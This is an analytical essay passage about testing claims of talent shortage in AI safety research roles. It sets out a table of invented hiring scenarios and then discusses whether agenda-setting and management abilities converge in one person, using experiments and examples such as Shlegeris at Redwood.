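A shortage claim that names a role still needs enough detail for someone to prove it wrong. The table below gives one invented claim for each role. In each case, the claim is that fewer people will meet the hiring bar and accept the terms than there are places.

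| | Agenda-setters | Team managers | Senior individual contributors | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer or funder | Grantmakers open to new research directions | Nonprofit labs with 10 to 30 staff | Nonprofits that test AI models | Funders with a list of projects that need a founder |
| Pay and place | $250,000 a year, anywhere | $250,000 a year, Berkeley or London | $350,000 a year, Berkeley | $200,000 a year and a $1 million starting budget, US or UK |
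| Hiring bar | After a month of conversations, two of three outside experts would assign five researchers to the person's agenda | Has managed five technical staff for two years, and can find the main flaw in three of four failed experiments | Has finished a six-month project with at most an hour of supervision a week, and an outside team got the same result | Has a plan that two of three outside experts endorse, and a co-founder or first employee ready to join |
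| Dates | January to December 2027 | January to June 2027 | January to June 2027 | January to December 2027 |
| Places | 10 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Result that would refute the claim | At least 10 people meet the bar and would accept | At least 20 people meet the bar and would accept | At least 30 people meet the bar and would accept | At least 12 people meet the bar and would accept |

The result that would refute the shortage claim includes qualified people whom employers or funders turn down, so both sides can be tested. If only eight people meet the bar for the 20 management posts and would accept one, such managers are scarce on those terms. If 25 people qualify and would accept, but half the posts are still empty in July, the employers' choices are a better explanation.

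Whoever runs the test has to set the bar before seeing any applicants, because an employer who raises it later can make almost any result look like a shortage. People outside the organization should judge who meets it. They should also count each person only once, in the role that person would choose, because otherwise the same few people could appear to fill several roles.

Repeating the test at higher pay would show how much money helps. Suppose six agenda-setters qualify and accept at $250,000. If 14 do at $400,000, the original offer was probably too low. If only seven do, the scarcity side has the better case, at least for that year.

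A further experiment could test whether combining the roles makes hiring harder. An organizer could find twenty similar labs that each need someone to choose projects and someone to manage people, then randomly assign ten to look for one person who does both and ten to look for two people. If eight labs in the second group filled both posts within six months and only two in the first group hired anyone, requiring one person to do both jobs would explain most of the difference. The second group would also spend more on salaries, so the organizer would have to give every lab enough money for two salaries.

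A funder that gives away $1 billion a year could easily afford such tests, but it would have trouble finding enough experts with time to judge the candidates, as the scarcity side would expect.

### Could "research lead" name a real kind of person?

This analysis assumes that the four roles are worth separating, and they may not be. MATS said that abilities tend to converge with experience, and the most persistent critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* doubted that the MATS types were real or captured much that mattered. Someone who has chosen good projects for ten years has probably also supervised people and raised money. Shlegeris is an example, since MATS listed him as a Connector and Kidd listed him as a founder. If most experienced people are like this, there is little point in counting agenda-setters and team managers separately, because the same people can do both jobs.

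If the objection is right, counting each role separately can hide a large shortage. Suppose ten people can each do any of three full-time roles, and each role has ten posts. Counted separately, each role has ten candidates for ten posts, so none looks short. Counting the roles together shows that there are only ten people for 30 posts, so 20 will stay empty.

A combined category also makes sense when an employer can't divide the work. A new lab with three staff can't have separate people choosing projects, supervising and raising money. Even in a larger lab, someone who looks closely at failed experiments may be the first to realize that the whole direction should change, so splitting the job could delay that decision by months.

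However, the best-known leads are a selected group, which weakens the case for convergence. If funders and employers mostly promote people with strong research records, nearly every successful lead will have one, whether or not the job requires it. Excellent managers with no publications will be missing from the group, so they can't serve as counterexamples.

People who can do every role still have to choose how to spend their time. Shlegeris admitted that he was more motivated to do original intellectual work than was ideal for Redwood. The lab might benefit from someone else taking over part of his job, even if he could do all of it well.

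Convergence also doesn't mean one program can produce what the field needs. A researcher who has good ideas but can't manage needs practice supervising, and a good manager with poor research taste needs time on research. Giving both the same fellowship because both might become research leads would waste much of the money.

Whether to count the two roles together therefore depends on how easily people can move between them. Suppose outside reviewers assessed 50 experienced agenda-setters for management posts and 50 experienced team managers for agenda-setting posts. If 45 in each group could switch within a few months, a single category would work well. If most of the agenda-setters could switch but only five of the managers could, a combined count would overstate the supply of agenda-setters.
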